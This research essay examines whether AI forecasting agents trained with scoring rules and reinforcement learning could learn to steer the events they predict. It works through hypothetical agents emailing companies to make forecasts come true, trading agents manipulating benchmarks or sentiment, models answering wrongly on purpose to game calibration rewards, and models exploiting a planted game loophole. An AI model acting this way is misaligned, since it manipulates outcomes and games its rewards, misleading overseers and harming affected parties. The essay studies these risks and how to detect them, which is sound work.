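Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks whether audits could keep the forecaster honest. In one of his models, an event starts with probability p, and publishing a forecast moves that probability part of the way towards the forecast. If p is 0.6 and the probability moves halfway, the model matches the crowdfunding example. The forecaster also expects to lose c times the squared distance between its forecast and 0.6.

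The best forecast is then 0.6 + 0.05/c, capped at 1. A penalty of c = 0.5 lowers it from 1 to 0.7, and c = 5 lowers it to 0.61. No finite penalty lowers it to 0.6, because the benefit of a lie is proportional to its size, and for a small enough lie the squared penalty is smaller than that benefit. Chan proves the same for every strictly proper scoring rule and every starting probability other than 0, 0.5 and 1.

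In his other model, extreme forecasts push the probability of the event towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. The forecaster then errs in the opposite direction and understates the favourite's chances.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee whatever the outcome and relying on the audit alone. The forecaster then does best by reporting p. But the auditor must be able to detect when a forecast departs from p, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. He also doubts that anyone knows how to impose audit penalties on an algorithm. A developer can easily subtract points from an AI system's reward, but would still need to know what the honest forecast was.

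### Forecasts for each possible response

Boeken and colleagues begin with cases where no honest forecast exists. Suppose policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above one half makes the outbreak impossible, and any other forecast makes it certain.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate probability for each policy response, such as a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. This *conditional forecast* stays correct whatever policymakers decide, as long as the forecast affects the outbreak only through their decision.

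Ordinary scoring rules still fail to reward correct conditional forecasts, because the principal sees only what happens after the chosen response. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds a quarter of the time. The decision-maker picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster sends her to the better option and expects a Brier score of 0.75. If the forecaster instead gives the better option a 20 percent chance, she picks the worse one, and the false forecast is never tested. The worse option's result is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score rises to about 0.81.

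Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal knows nothing about how forecasts affect the choice, no ordinary scoring rule elicits correct forecasts in every case, except a useless one that always gives the same score. They offer two ways around this problem and cite a third, which makes forecasters compete.

One solution is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. Suppose success is worth one point. The honest forecast earns 0.5 on average and the lie earns 0.25, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying. The principal can also add a proper score to reward accuracy about the chosen option, but she must scale it down so that it can't outweigh the difference between any two options. This works if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best according to the forecast. Like the company's bonus for shipping on time, this payment gives the forecaster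 a stake in the outcome.

The other is to stop rewarding predictability. Steering pays because it shrinks q(1 − q), the part of the Brier score that a forecaster loses to uncertainty. The principal would like to charge only for inaccuracy, (p − q)², but one outcome does not reveal q. With n outcomes that follow the same forecast, n being at least 2, she can charge

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

where r is the share of events that happened. On average this equals (p − q)² exactly. In the crowdfunding example, a forecast of 1 would cost 0.04 and a forecast of 0.6 would cost nothing, so the honest forecast wins.

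This penalty is zero at every fixed point, so the newspaper's AI would be indifferent between publishing 0.1 and 0.9 about the bank. The method also needs several outcomes with the same probability, which is plausible for similar crowdfunding campaigns but not for a presidential election.

### Do readers react?

A published forecast can steer an event only if changing the forecast would change the event's probability. Elections offer some of the best evidence, because millions of people see the forecasts and can respond by voting or staying at home. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) ran a survey experiment that showed 4,151 Americans forecasts as either a candidate's chance of winning or an expected share of the vote. Those who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leading candidate would win. About one in ten people confused the chance of winning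 with the share of the vote.

The survey did not show a significant effect on whether people intended to vote, so Westwood and colleagues also ran a game that simulated elections, in which voting had a cost. Participants voted less as the forecast probability moved away from 50:50, while forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect.

*So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) reviews the dispute that followed. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that probabilities make people expect a more decisive win, but their combined studies of 854 people found no significant effect on voting intentions (p = 0.13). Westwood's team replied that 93 percent of their own survey respondents said they would vote, which left little room for an effect to appear, and that stated intentions reveal little unless voting requires some sacrifice.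 Gelman considers the null result too noisy to settle the matter and says he does not know whether forecasts can swing an election.

Urminsky also points out that a change in turnout may have little effect on who wins. In a close race, where a few votes matter, people get similar impressions from forecasts given as probabilities and as vote shares. In a lopsided race the impressions differ more, but many more people would have to stay at home to change the result.

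Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls, although exit polls reveal far more than a forecast does. They also report that telephone calls describing a close race raised turnout among the people reached, while postcards had no effect. One of the postcard studies, *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), was a field experiment during the 2010 elections for US governors. The recipients may not have read the postcards.

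Markets can respond to a forecast within minutes. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. According to Westwood and colleagues, the odds on PredictIt rose above 50 percent during the error, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Kid Rock poll had moved PredictIt prices similarly the year before.

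If confident forecasts keep a leader's supporters at home, a forecaster rewarded with the Brier score should understate the leader's chances. Suppose publishing a forecast of p gives the leader a 0.9 − 0.2p chance of winning. The honest forecast is 75 percent, since publishing it makes the true chance 75 percent. But a forecast of about 71 percent has the best expected score, and it raises the true chance to about 76 percent. Understating improves the expected score by less than 0.002, so the forecaster has little reason to lie when readers react this weakly.

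None of these studies tested forecasts written by AI systems, and there is no known measurement of how a widely read AI forecast changed its event. The nearest evidence concerns prediction markets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports that people have begun to use market odds alongside polls to judge public opinion, but it describes the effect of those odds on elections as unresolved. Readers might trust an AI forecast more or less than a market price, and f could be steep for one question and flat for another.

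## Training search agents on live and on resolved questions

Reinforcement learning can reward a forecaster for steering only if something it does during training affects the event. That depends partly on whether the training questions are live or resolved. The answer to a *live question* is still unknown when the agent forecasts, while the answer to a *resolved question* is already fixed and the developer hides it from the agent. In 2026 several teams used reinforcement learning to train search agents, some on live questions and others on resolved ones, with otherwise similar methods.

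### A day in FutureWorld

Each day, FutureWorld, the training system built by Han and colleagues, collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions. A language model then removes questions that are trivial, unsafe to publish or impossible to settle from public evidence. About 2,000 questions remain, and the system selects 500 that cover many subjects with little repetition.

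At 20:00 the agent receives questions whose answers should appear the next day. Its only tool is Google search, which it must use at least once before giving a probability. It makes four *rollouts* for each question, each a complete attempt from the first search to the final probability. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the four attempts can follow different leads and reach different forecasts.

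At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and calculates the rewards. Each rollout earns −(p − y)², the negative Brier score, and a response that is not a valid probability earns −1. The system then updates the model on the scored rollouts. Over five days, it dropped about 36 percent of the questions because it could not find an outcome, for example when a website posted its results late. At that rate, 500 questions yield about 1,300 scored rollouts.

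Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a copy of each model every day and later tested the untrained originals and all the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while Brier error and calibration error fell. Because the questions were the same for every copy, the improvement cannot be due to an easier batch. In a separate five-day test with other kinds of questions, every trained model beat its original, and some beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. But Han and colleagues did not train a matching model on resolved questions, so their results do not show that training on live questions works better.

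People could change the answers to some of FutureWorld's questions. One asks which words Google will use on its next earnings call, and the 22 options include "Banana" and "TikTok". A single executive could settle either by saying the word. Another asks whether Donald Trump will visit North Korea by the end of April. Both questions come from the daily benchmark that Han and colleagues use for testing. Their example from training is the Dallas temperature question, but none of the three filters on training questions checks whether somebody could change the answer.

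### Replaying questions from the past

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on resolved questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market. The agent must forecast as if it were 7 to 90 days before the answer came out. It can take up to ten turns, including up to three web searches. It can also read web pages, financial data and old versions of Wikipedia articles, and extend a trend into the future. None of its tools can post, trade or send a message.

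The agent searches today's web, which may contain the answer, so everything it retrieves goes through three filters. A blocklist excludes prediction-market sites and their copies. A date filter drops pages from after the cutoff and deletes lines that mention later facts. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, then reads each remaining result and removes those that reveal the outcome.

In one rollout, the agent had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The filters rejected two of the pages it requested. It then found an April article about nuclear negotiations and raised its estimate from 8 to 75 percent. After reading that mediators were conducting the talks, it submitted a forecast of 20 percent. The question had resolved as no, so the forecast scored 0.96. Because the outcome was already settled before the rollout, nothing the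 agent did in training could change it.

Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on 2,113 questions and tested it on 265 later ones. Each question had attracted at least $5,000 in trading and had a market price between 10 and 90 percent on the forecast date. Training made a single pass through the questions, with eight rollouts for each. The reward was based on the Brier score. An agent that submitted no forecast got 0.55, less than the 0.75 it could guarantee by forecasting 50 percent.

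The trained agent averaged 0.746 on the test questions, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.744 and further ahead of three other commercial models. All five scored below the 0.750 that a forecaster would get by answering 50 percent every time. The market prices, which Afifi and colleagues hid from the agents, scored 0.811.

Training improved the agent's calibration, reducing the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. The agent also answered nearly all the questions, up from 79 percent. It made fewer search attempts, 2.25 per rollout instead of 3.8, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Rewarding a forecast can therefore change what an agent does before it forecasts, and training would have to teach steering in the same way.

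Forecast-Dojo replaces the live web with a news archive and holds 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated articles. Ye, Wang and colleagues used it to train a small model to imitate a larger model's rollouts, which cut the small model's error on Brier's original scale from 0.924 to 0.749. In AlphaBet, Ye, Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the same events, and their model's error fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as that of the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

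Systems that train on resolved questions need careful filters to keep the agent from finding answers that already exist. FutureWorld doesn't need these filters because its agent searches before the questions resolve, when nobody knows the answers but somebody could still change them.

### How a group of rollouts earns credit

FutureWorld, AlphaBet and the system by Afifi and colleagues all use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several rollouts on the same question. Training makes a rollout's steps more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. In AlphaBet, a rollout's credit is its score minus the group's average.

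No team has reported that its agent learned to steer the events it predicts. The argument below is an inference from the published training recipes, applied to a hypothetical version of FutureWorld whose agent can also send email.

Suppose the question is whether a company will answer an open letter by tomorrow evening, and the chance is even. Three rollouts search, find nothing useful and report 0.5, which scores 0.75 whatever happens. The fourth emails the company's press office, which raises the chance of an answer to 90 percent, and reports 0.9. Its expected score is 0.91 and the group's average is 0.79, so it gets a credit of 0.12. Training then makes its steps more likely, including the email.

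A rollout gets no credit for sending the email alone. If the fourth rollout sends it but still reports 0.5, all four rollouts score 0.75 and training has nothing to reinforce. The same is true if all four send emails and report 0.9, because their scores are again equal. The table shows the expected credit when different numbers of rollouts act, assuming that one email raises the chance to 90 percent and more emails have no further effect.

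| Rollouts that send an email and report 0.9 | Credit for each of these | Credit for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| 2 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| 3 | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | (none left) |

When only some of the four rollouts send emails, those rollouts score better than the others. So if the behaviour ever appeared during training, training could keep making it more common until nearly every rollout sent emails.

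The reason to steer here differs slightly from the engineer's reason to delay a release. All four rollouts face the same outcome, so if the event ends up with probability q′, they all lose the same q′(1 − q′) to uncertainty, and this loss cancels when the system subtracts the group's average score. A rollout's expected credit is the group's average squared error, measured from q′, minus its own. Training therefore rewards a rollout for being closer to the true probability than the others are, which gives an advantage to a rollout that has just changed the event.

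This comparison can reward steering that the plain Brier score discourages. Suppose one rollout raises the event's chance from 30 to 50 percent and reports 0.5. Its expected score falls from 0.79 to 0.75, because the event has become harder to predict. But the other three still report 0.3, and their expected scores fall to 0.71, so the rollout that interfered is above average and earns a credit of 0.03. In the company's prediction market, subtracting the previous forecaster's score distorted the incentives in a similar way.

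The shared outcome also weakens the link between the email and its reward. A rollout that sends no email but happens to report 0.9 scores as well as one that sends the email and reports 0.9. Training favours the email only if the rollouts that send it also tend to make bolder forecasts. A capable model that sent the email would probably make a bolder forecast in the same rollout, because it would know about the email when it chose its probability.

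FutureWorld drops questions without an answer, so an agent could not gain by delaying an announcement past the deadline. But FutureWorld takes many of its answers from the websites that supplied the questions. For those questions, changing the web page that gives the answer would bring an agent the same reward as changing the event.

### The same email on a resolved question

On a resolved question, the email is sent too late to change the outcome. Suppose the evidence again points to an even chance, so about half of such questions resolve as yes. A rollout that sends an email and reports 0.9 scores 0.99 on the questions that resolved as yes and 0.19 on the others, an average of 0.59. The three rollouts that report 0.5 score 0.75. The email rollout scores 0.12 below the group's average, so training discourages sending the email and reporting 0.9 exactly as strongly as it encouraged it on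 the live question.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version of this point for AlphaBet. They compare the agent with an ideal forecaster who knows all the news available on the forecast date. The agent can fall short by missing useful evidence or by assigning the wrong probability given the evidence it has. They show that maximising the expected score is the same as minimising the sum of these two shortfalls.

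They also measured improvements in search and in the use of evidence by giving articles that different agents had found to models without search tools. These models' Brier error was 0.011 to 0.016 lower with articles chosen by the trained agent than with articles chosen by the untrained one. When both agents read the same articles, the trained agent's error was about 0.06 lower. Most of the gain therefore came from better use of the evidence, but training also improved the search.

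Ye, Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that the proof assumes the agent's behaviour does not affect the outcome. This assumption always holds when training replays past events, but it may fail when the questions are live.

The penalty on resolved questions also depends on how the training method scales credit. The original version of GRPO divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When one rollout in a group of four differs from three identical ones, its credit is then always 1.73 or −1.73, however large the difference. On the resolved question, the rollout that reports 0.9 gets each value half the time, so its average credit is zero and the penalty disappears. On the live question, the same rollout would still gain an average credit of about 1.39.

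Bereket and Leskovec's *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division makes models overconfident about events that involve chance. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had already removed it from a version of their system, described in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), because it shrinks the large penalties for confident mistakes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained AlphaBet with and without the division. With it, the agent's probabilities got steadily worse during training, although it picked the right answer about as often. Han and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues say only that they use GRPO, not whether they kept the division, so it is unclear how strongly the training of either system discourages unjustified confidence.

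### From training to use

FutureWorld's agent can only search Google, so it has almost no power over the events it forecasts. Steering would be a concern if the same daily training loop were used with tools that can write, trade or contact people.

Even with such tools, the agent would have to try steering often enough for training to reinforce it. If one rollout in a thousand sent an email that could change the outcome, FutureWorld would record about one such rollout a day. The email would sometimes fail, and a forecast of 0.9 would lose more credit from a failure than it would gain from a success. Experiments are needed to show whether learning systems find a way to influence their targets under realistic conditions.

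Steering cannot succeed while an agent trains on resolved questions, but people may later use the agent on live questions and may also give it more tools, such as email. If the agent could only search during training, that training neither rewarded nor punished it for sending email. Its behaviour with an email account would depend on what the underlying model had learned elsewhere and on how it generalised from the forecasting task.

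Adding an email tool to the replayed questions would not solve this, because training there penalizes the unjustified forecast of 0.9 rather than the email. A rollout that sends an email and reports 0.5 scores the same as one that reports 0.5 without sending anything, so the habit of sending emails could survive. Deducting points for each message would weaken the habit but also discourage harmless requests for information.

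It is also hard to tell from replayed questions what an agent has learned. One agent might have learned to report the probability that its evidence supports, and another to do whatever improves its score. On a resolved question, both would research carefully and report honestly, because nothing else would improve their scores. They might behave differently only when a live question gave them a chance to interfere with the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that trained models might pursue a different objective on new questions, and that concern applies here.

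The papers on these systems give little attention to the possibility that an agent might learn to change the outcomes it predicts. Han and colleagues do not consider it, though they warn that better forecasting agents could support speculative trading or political targeting, and that people might rely too much on uncertain predictions. Afifi and colleagues do not consider it either. They hope to give future agents more actions, but the example they mention is running statistical models in a sealed environment, which would help an agent calculate without giving it any new influence.

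### Separating the search from the reward

A developer can use live questions without rewarding the agent's actions based on the outcome. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two teams of AI agents. A search team gathers evidence while the question is open, and the system saves all of it. Once the answer is known, reinforcement learning trains only the prediction team, which reads the saved evidence and cannot search for more.

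Chen and colleagues designed this system to stop an agent from searching again after an event and looking up the answer, and to keep reinforcement learning from teaching it to produce evidence that gives the answer away. The same separation would also block the reward for steering, because the prediction team, whose reward is based on the outcome, starts its training rollouts after the event is over. In effect, the system turns live questions into resolved ones before it trains on them.

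The search team instead improves through feedback from another model, which grades its past work against a written list of standards without seeing the outcomes. The system then turns the useful lessons into written advice for later searches. Chen and colleagues withhold the outcomes because a correct forecast is an imperfect sign of good reasoning. If a searcher sent an email that made a forecast come true, the email's success would not affect the grade.

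The complete system ranked first for three weeks in a row on FutureX, a weekly contest with live questions. Training the prediction team with reinforcement learning contributed modestly to this result, raising accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 percentage points for each of the two models Chen and colleagues tested.

### Rewarding good research

Some developers remove the outcome from the reward. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained DeepForecaster entirely on the quality of its research. The agent works in segments and ends each one with a summary of its evidence and current forecast. The language model GLM-5.2 then grades the segment without being shown the event's outcome.

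The judge grades the agent's searches, its treatment of evidence, its reasoning, its probabilities and the accuracy of its summary. Each has three criteria, scored 0, 1 or 2 points, and the system converts the total into a reward between 0 and 1. A serious violation, such as inventing a fact or using a leaked outcome, lowers the reward to −1.

Chai and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. Training on outcomes is slow because many questions take weeks or months to resolve. Outcomes are also a poor measure of how well an agent researches and reasons. They checked 150 rollouts on 30 live questions by hand and found that rollouts with errors in research or reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. Rewarding outcomes would therefore have reinforced many of those errors.

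Han and colleagues disagree, arguing that rewarding the research process leaves a gap between what the agent learns to do and the real aim of predicting correctly. DeepForecaster's results give some support to both sides. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.808 on ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and 0.838 on 126 recent Polymarket questions. Afterwards, the better of two trained versions scored 0.849 and 0.853 on the same tests. The market prices scored 0.866 on the Polymarket questions. But when Chai and colleagues used the same kind of reward and learning algorithm on a model that did not work in segments, its accuracy on the Polymarket questions fell from about 70 to 65 percent.

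The main benefit for preventing steering is that the judge never receives the outcome, so the agent gains nothing by making an event more predictable or by changing the recorded result. An email could still increase the agent's reward by producing evidence. If the press office replies that an answer to the open letter is coming, the agent has a reliable source for a forecast of 90 percent. The judge rewards reliable sources and well-supported probabilities, and the serious violations that Chai and colleagues mention do not include interfering with the event.

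A developer could add interference to that list. Unlike a Brier score, the judge's assessment takes into account the steps that led to the forecast, so the judge might detect the email. It would still have to distinguish a request for information from an attempt to change the company's decision, and the same message might be both.

If a developer trained several agents on research quality and kept the one with the best record on live questions, that selection could still favour steering. The Scientist AI proposal, by contrast, would forbid any loop that lets the consequences of a system's predictions shape its training.

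## Experiments on whether learning systems find an influence channel

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selecting systems by their results leads them to steer. Their learners were very small, some with only one or two adjustable numbers. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner could score better by changing its own future data but its training method never leads it to do so. Their experiments look for changes in training that lead learners to act on such incentives.

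### Two tests with a built-in channel

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers drawn from bell curves centred on zero. It loses the squared error of each prediction, so the best prediction for both is zero. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that predicts honestly loses an average of 2 points a round. A learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the second number loses only about 1.25, because the bad prediction adds 0.25 to its loss but it can now predict the first number exactly.

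The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the training method to count only the current reward, so they wanted the learner to defect. A learner fails the test if it cooperates, because it is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

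### Which training methods used the channel

Learners almost never exploited the influence channel under ordinary training. They did so much more often when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, learners often exploited the channel in both tests.

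In the prisoner's dilemma, this selection step compares the learners' rewards in the last round of each interval. By then, a learner that has cooperated throughout gets 0 and one that has defected throughout gets −0.5, so the cooperator survives.

Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this was due to a correlation between cooperation and reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards, although cooperating never raises the current reward.

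They tested the two explanations separately. First they replaced population-based training with an outer layer of reinforcement learning that maximised total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round, as the first explanation predicts.

Krueger and colleagues tested for the correlation alone with Q-learning, which keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. Even without selection between learners, 10 of 30 runs ended up mostly cooperating, and some still did when the researchers extended the experiment from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds. This is probably because a spell of defection earns 0.5 in its first round and −0.5 in every later round, so the average for defecting soon falls back to the average for cooperating. But the result depended on a contrived start, in which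 each learner had one artificial memory of a bad defection and "cooperate" as its previous move. Without these, they always learned to defect.

Ordinary training passed these tests because the benefit of cooperating arrived one round too late to count, so its success gives little reassurance about forecasting agents. In the FutureWorld example, the email's benefit arrives within the same rollout, so ordinary training could reward it. Ordinary training would not reward an action that only makes later questions easier, such as persuading a company to publish its results on a fixed timetable, but selecting among agents after months of live forecasting could.

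### Moving learners between worlds

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. Several learners train in separate copies of the same environment, and each moves to the next copy after every round. If a learner cooperates, the extra point goes to a rival, so the cooperator's standing is lower at selection.

| Training method in the prisoner's dilemma | Without swapping | With swapping |
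|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Often cooperates if the population is large and the intervals are short | Close to ordinary training, but up to 20 percent cooperation with 10 learners and selection every round |
| Outer layer of reinforcement learning | Cooperates if the interval is longer than one round | Much less cooperation |
| Q-learning | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs | Never mostly cooperates |

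The remedy assumes that the copies do not affect one another, and it works best when there are more copies than rounds between selections. Forecasters of real events share one world, so they cannot each have a separate copy. A developer could rotate agents among companies or cities, so that an agent that made one company more predictable would not be the next to forecast it. This would remove the reward for making later events easier to predict, but an agent could still improve its score on the current question by sending an email that influences the outcome.

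### A recommender that changes its audience

Context swapping failed in Krueger and colleagues' more realistic experiment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current user will click and puts one article at the top of the page. Users become more interested in the topic they see there, and those who like the top article visit more often. A network could therefore become more accurate by learning what users want, changing what they want, or filling the site with users who are easy to predict.

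Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 networks each, with and without a selection step that copied the most accurate networks every ten rounds. Selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. In most runs the audience shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred rounds.

Better predictors might simply cause more change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks with the same accuracy. The selected networks changed their audiences less than the others did below 60 percent accuracy and more above it, perhaps because only a fairly good predictor can exploit the channel. The simulation has these effects on users built in, so it provides evidence that selection can amplify them, but little evidence of how strong they are on a real news site.

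Context swapping had no clear effect on how much the selected networks changed their audiences, and it slowed learning in the other networks. The 20 audiences became less alike during training, so recommendations that suited one audience no longer suited the next.

### Trading agents that move prices

The recommender experiment rewarded accurate predictions, but later experiments with more capable learners mostly rewarded profit. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a simulated market whose trades determine a benchmark. Benchmarks such as the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) settle other contracts, much as a resolution source settles a forecasting question. One trader also holds outside contracts whose value depends on the benchmark. The many others have no stake in the benchmark and follow simple fixed rules.

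*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) describes an earlier version of the model, which also gave the manipulator simple rules. The 2022 paper adds strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but more than made up for it on its outside contracts. Under natural assumptions, the losers include anyone on the other side of those contracts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites the experiment as an example of an agent learning to manipulate a benchmark when its training rewarded only profit.

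Like the engineer after she has made her forecast, the manipulator has a preferred direction, but it has one from the start because of its outside contracts. It pays to steer by trading at a loss.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent a way to influence another trader through social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1. A language model, Llama 3.2, turned that second number into a gloomy or enthusiastic post about the stock. The other trader read a sample of the posts, judged their tone and traded accordingly. The market replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for nine securities. The first agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what either of its choices did.

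In the control condition, both traders were active but the first could not post. Allowing it to post raised its average daily profit from about $533 to $803, with increases for seven of the nine securities, and the trader that read its posts lost more. Byrd concludes that the first trader had learned to influence prices through its posts.

The 50 percent increase is weaker evidence for this than it appears. For seven of the nine securities, the standard deviation of daily profit was more than $1,300 in both conditions, and Byrd does not report a significance test. The experiment also lacks a condition in which the agent's posts have a random tone, so it is hard to separate the effect of a learned strategy from the effect of simply adding posts to the feed.

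### Language models that predict their own success

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 scored language-model agents on forecasts of outside events that the agents could also change. *Prediction Arena* (2026) lets models trade on real prediction markets, but their only tools are trading, web search and a notebook, and their positions are too small to move prices. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores models on Polymarket questions and argues that a strictly proper score separates accuracy from strategic behaviour, which is reasonable for agents that can only look things up.

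In the closest experiments, a model predicts whether its own answer will be right, an event it controls almost completely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. They point out that a reward for well-calibrated confidence might teach a model to give answers that are certain to be wrong. Suppose the reward is the Brier score alone, on which 1 is perfect, and the model has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. Its expected score is 0.76 if it gives its best answer and reports 60 percent confidence, but 1 if it writes nonsense and reports 0 percent.

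Damani and colleagues add one point for a correct answer, like the company's bonus for shipping on time. An honest attempt is then worth 1.36, while nonsense is still worth 1. They prove that this reward always favours the answer most likely to be correct. The proof fails for the logarithmic score because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. With a one-point bonus and natural logarithms, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right would still score higher on average by deliberately answering wrongly.

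The combined reward worked as intended. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it answered 62.1 percent of questions correctly on a test that requires combining facts from several passages, compared with 63.0 percent for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its average calibration error was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for the other model. Damani and colleagues' main comparison did not include a model trained on the Brier score alone, so it is unclear whether such a model would have learned the nonsense strategy.

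*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the idea to an agent that takes many steps. The agent carries out tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household, and at every step gives the probability that it will eventually succeed. GRPO compares the agent's six attempts at each task. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each combining a Brier-type score with a reward for success.

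The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1 percent of its attempts, and the four trained agents in 18.9 to 20.3 percent. Calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, largely because the agents learned how rarely they succeed. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, training with one of these rewards raised the success rate from 14.6 to 26.2 percent. These figures show no sign of deliberate failure, but the reward for success made it a poor strategy under the plain Brier score. Without that reward, an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time would expect a score of 0.84 from an honest attempt and 1 from giving up. Training an agent without the success reward would be an easy and direct test of whether training on the forecast score alone leads to sabotage.

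Agents in other recent systems also forecast the results of their own choices. *WMLLM* (2026) describes an agent that must predict the result of its proposed solution before trying it, and the size of the error affects its reward. Such an agent might gain by proposing dull solutions with predictable results, unless the rest of its reward outweighs that. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had models forecast how well research ideas would perform, including some they had written themselves. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about others, but this experiment tested for biased forecasts, not steering.

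A language model may also find a channel without further training, by trying things and remembering what worked. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this by planting a loophole in the word game Wordle that revealed the answer. Three models, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 20 series of ten games with a memory that carried over between games. They often needed several games to discover the loophole, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never used it. A forecasting agent that remembers its scores on past questions could learn in the same way from an email that helped make its forecast come true.

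### Measuring steering by random assignment

As with the engineer, a developer can detect steering with a randomised comparison but not by checking calibration. Suppose the developer collects 400 live questions about whether companies will answer an open letter by Friday. For each question, the developer tosses a coin to decide whether the agent works on it with all its tools or never sees it.

Of the 200 questions the agent never sees, 80 resolve as yes. Of the 200 it works on, 120 do, and its forecasts for these average 60 percent. The agent looks well calibrated, but the companies it works on answer 20 percentage points more often than the others, a gap that research alone could not produce. If the agent had no effect, a gap this large would appear less than once in 10,000 such experiments. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect is about 10 to 30 points.

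An agent could make some events more likely and others less likely while leaving the total unchanged, like the engineer who helped half of her releases and sabotaged the rest. To detect this, the developer can ask an independent forecaster for probabilities before tossing the coin, then compare similar questions with each other. In the following example, the agent makes likely events more likely and unlikely events less likely.

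| Independent forecast | Yes, without the agent | Yes, with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| 70 percent | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| All questions | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Even this would miss an agent that chooses events with an even chance of happening and arbitrarily picks which way to push them. To catch it, the developer can randomise the agent's messages instead of its questions. The agent works on every question and gives its forecast immediately after writing to a company, and a coin toss then decides whether the system delivers the message. Suppose the agent gives half of the companies a 90 percent chance of answering and the rest a 10 percent chance. If the forecasts match the results when the messages are delivered, but 50 percent of both groups answer when the messages are blocked, the messages changed the companies' decisions. If the agent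 had based its forecasts on evidence it already had, blocking the messages would make no difference. The same design works for a public forecaster that publishes a random half of its forecasts and keeps the others secret until the questions resolve.

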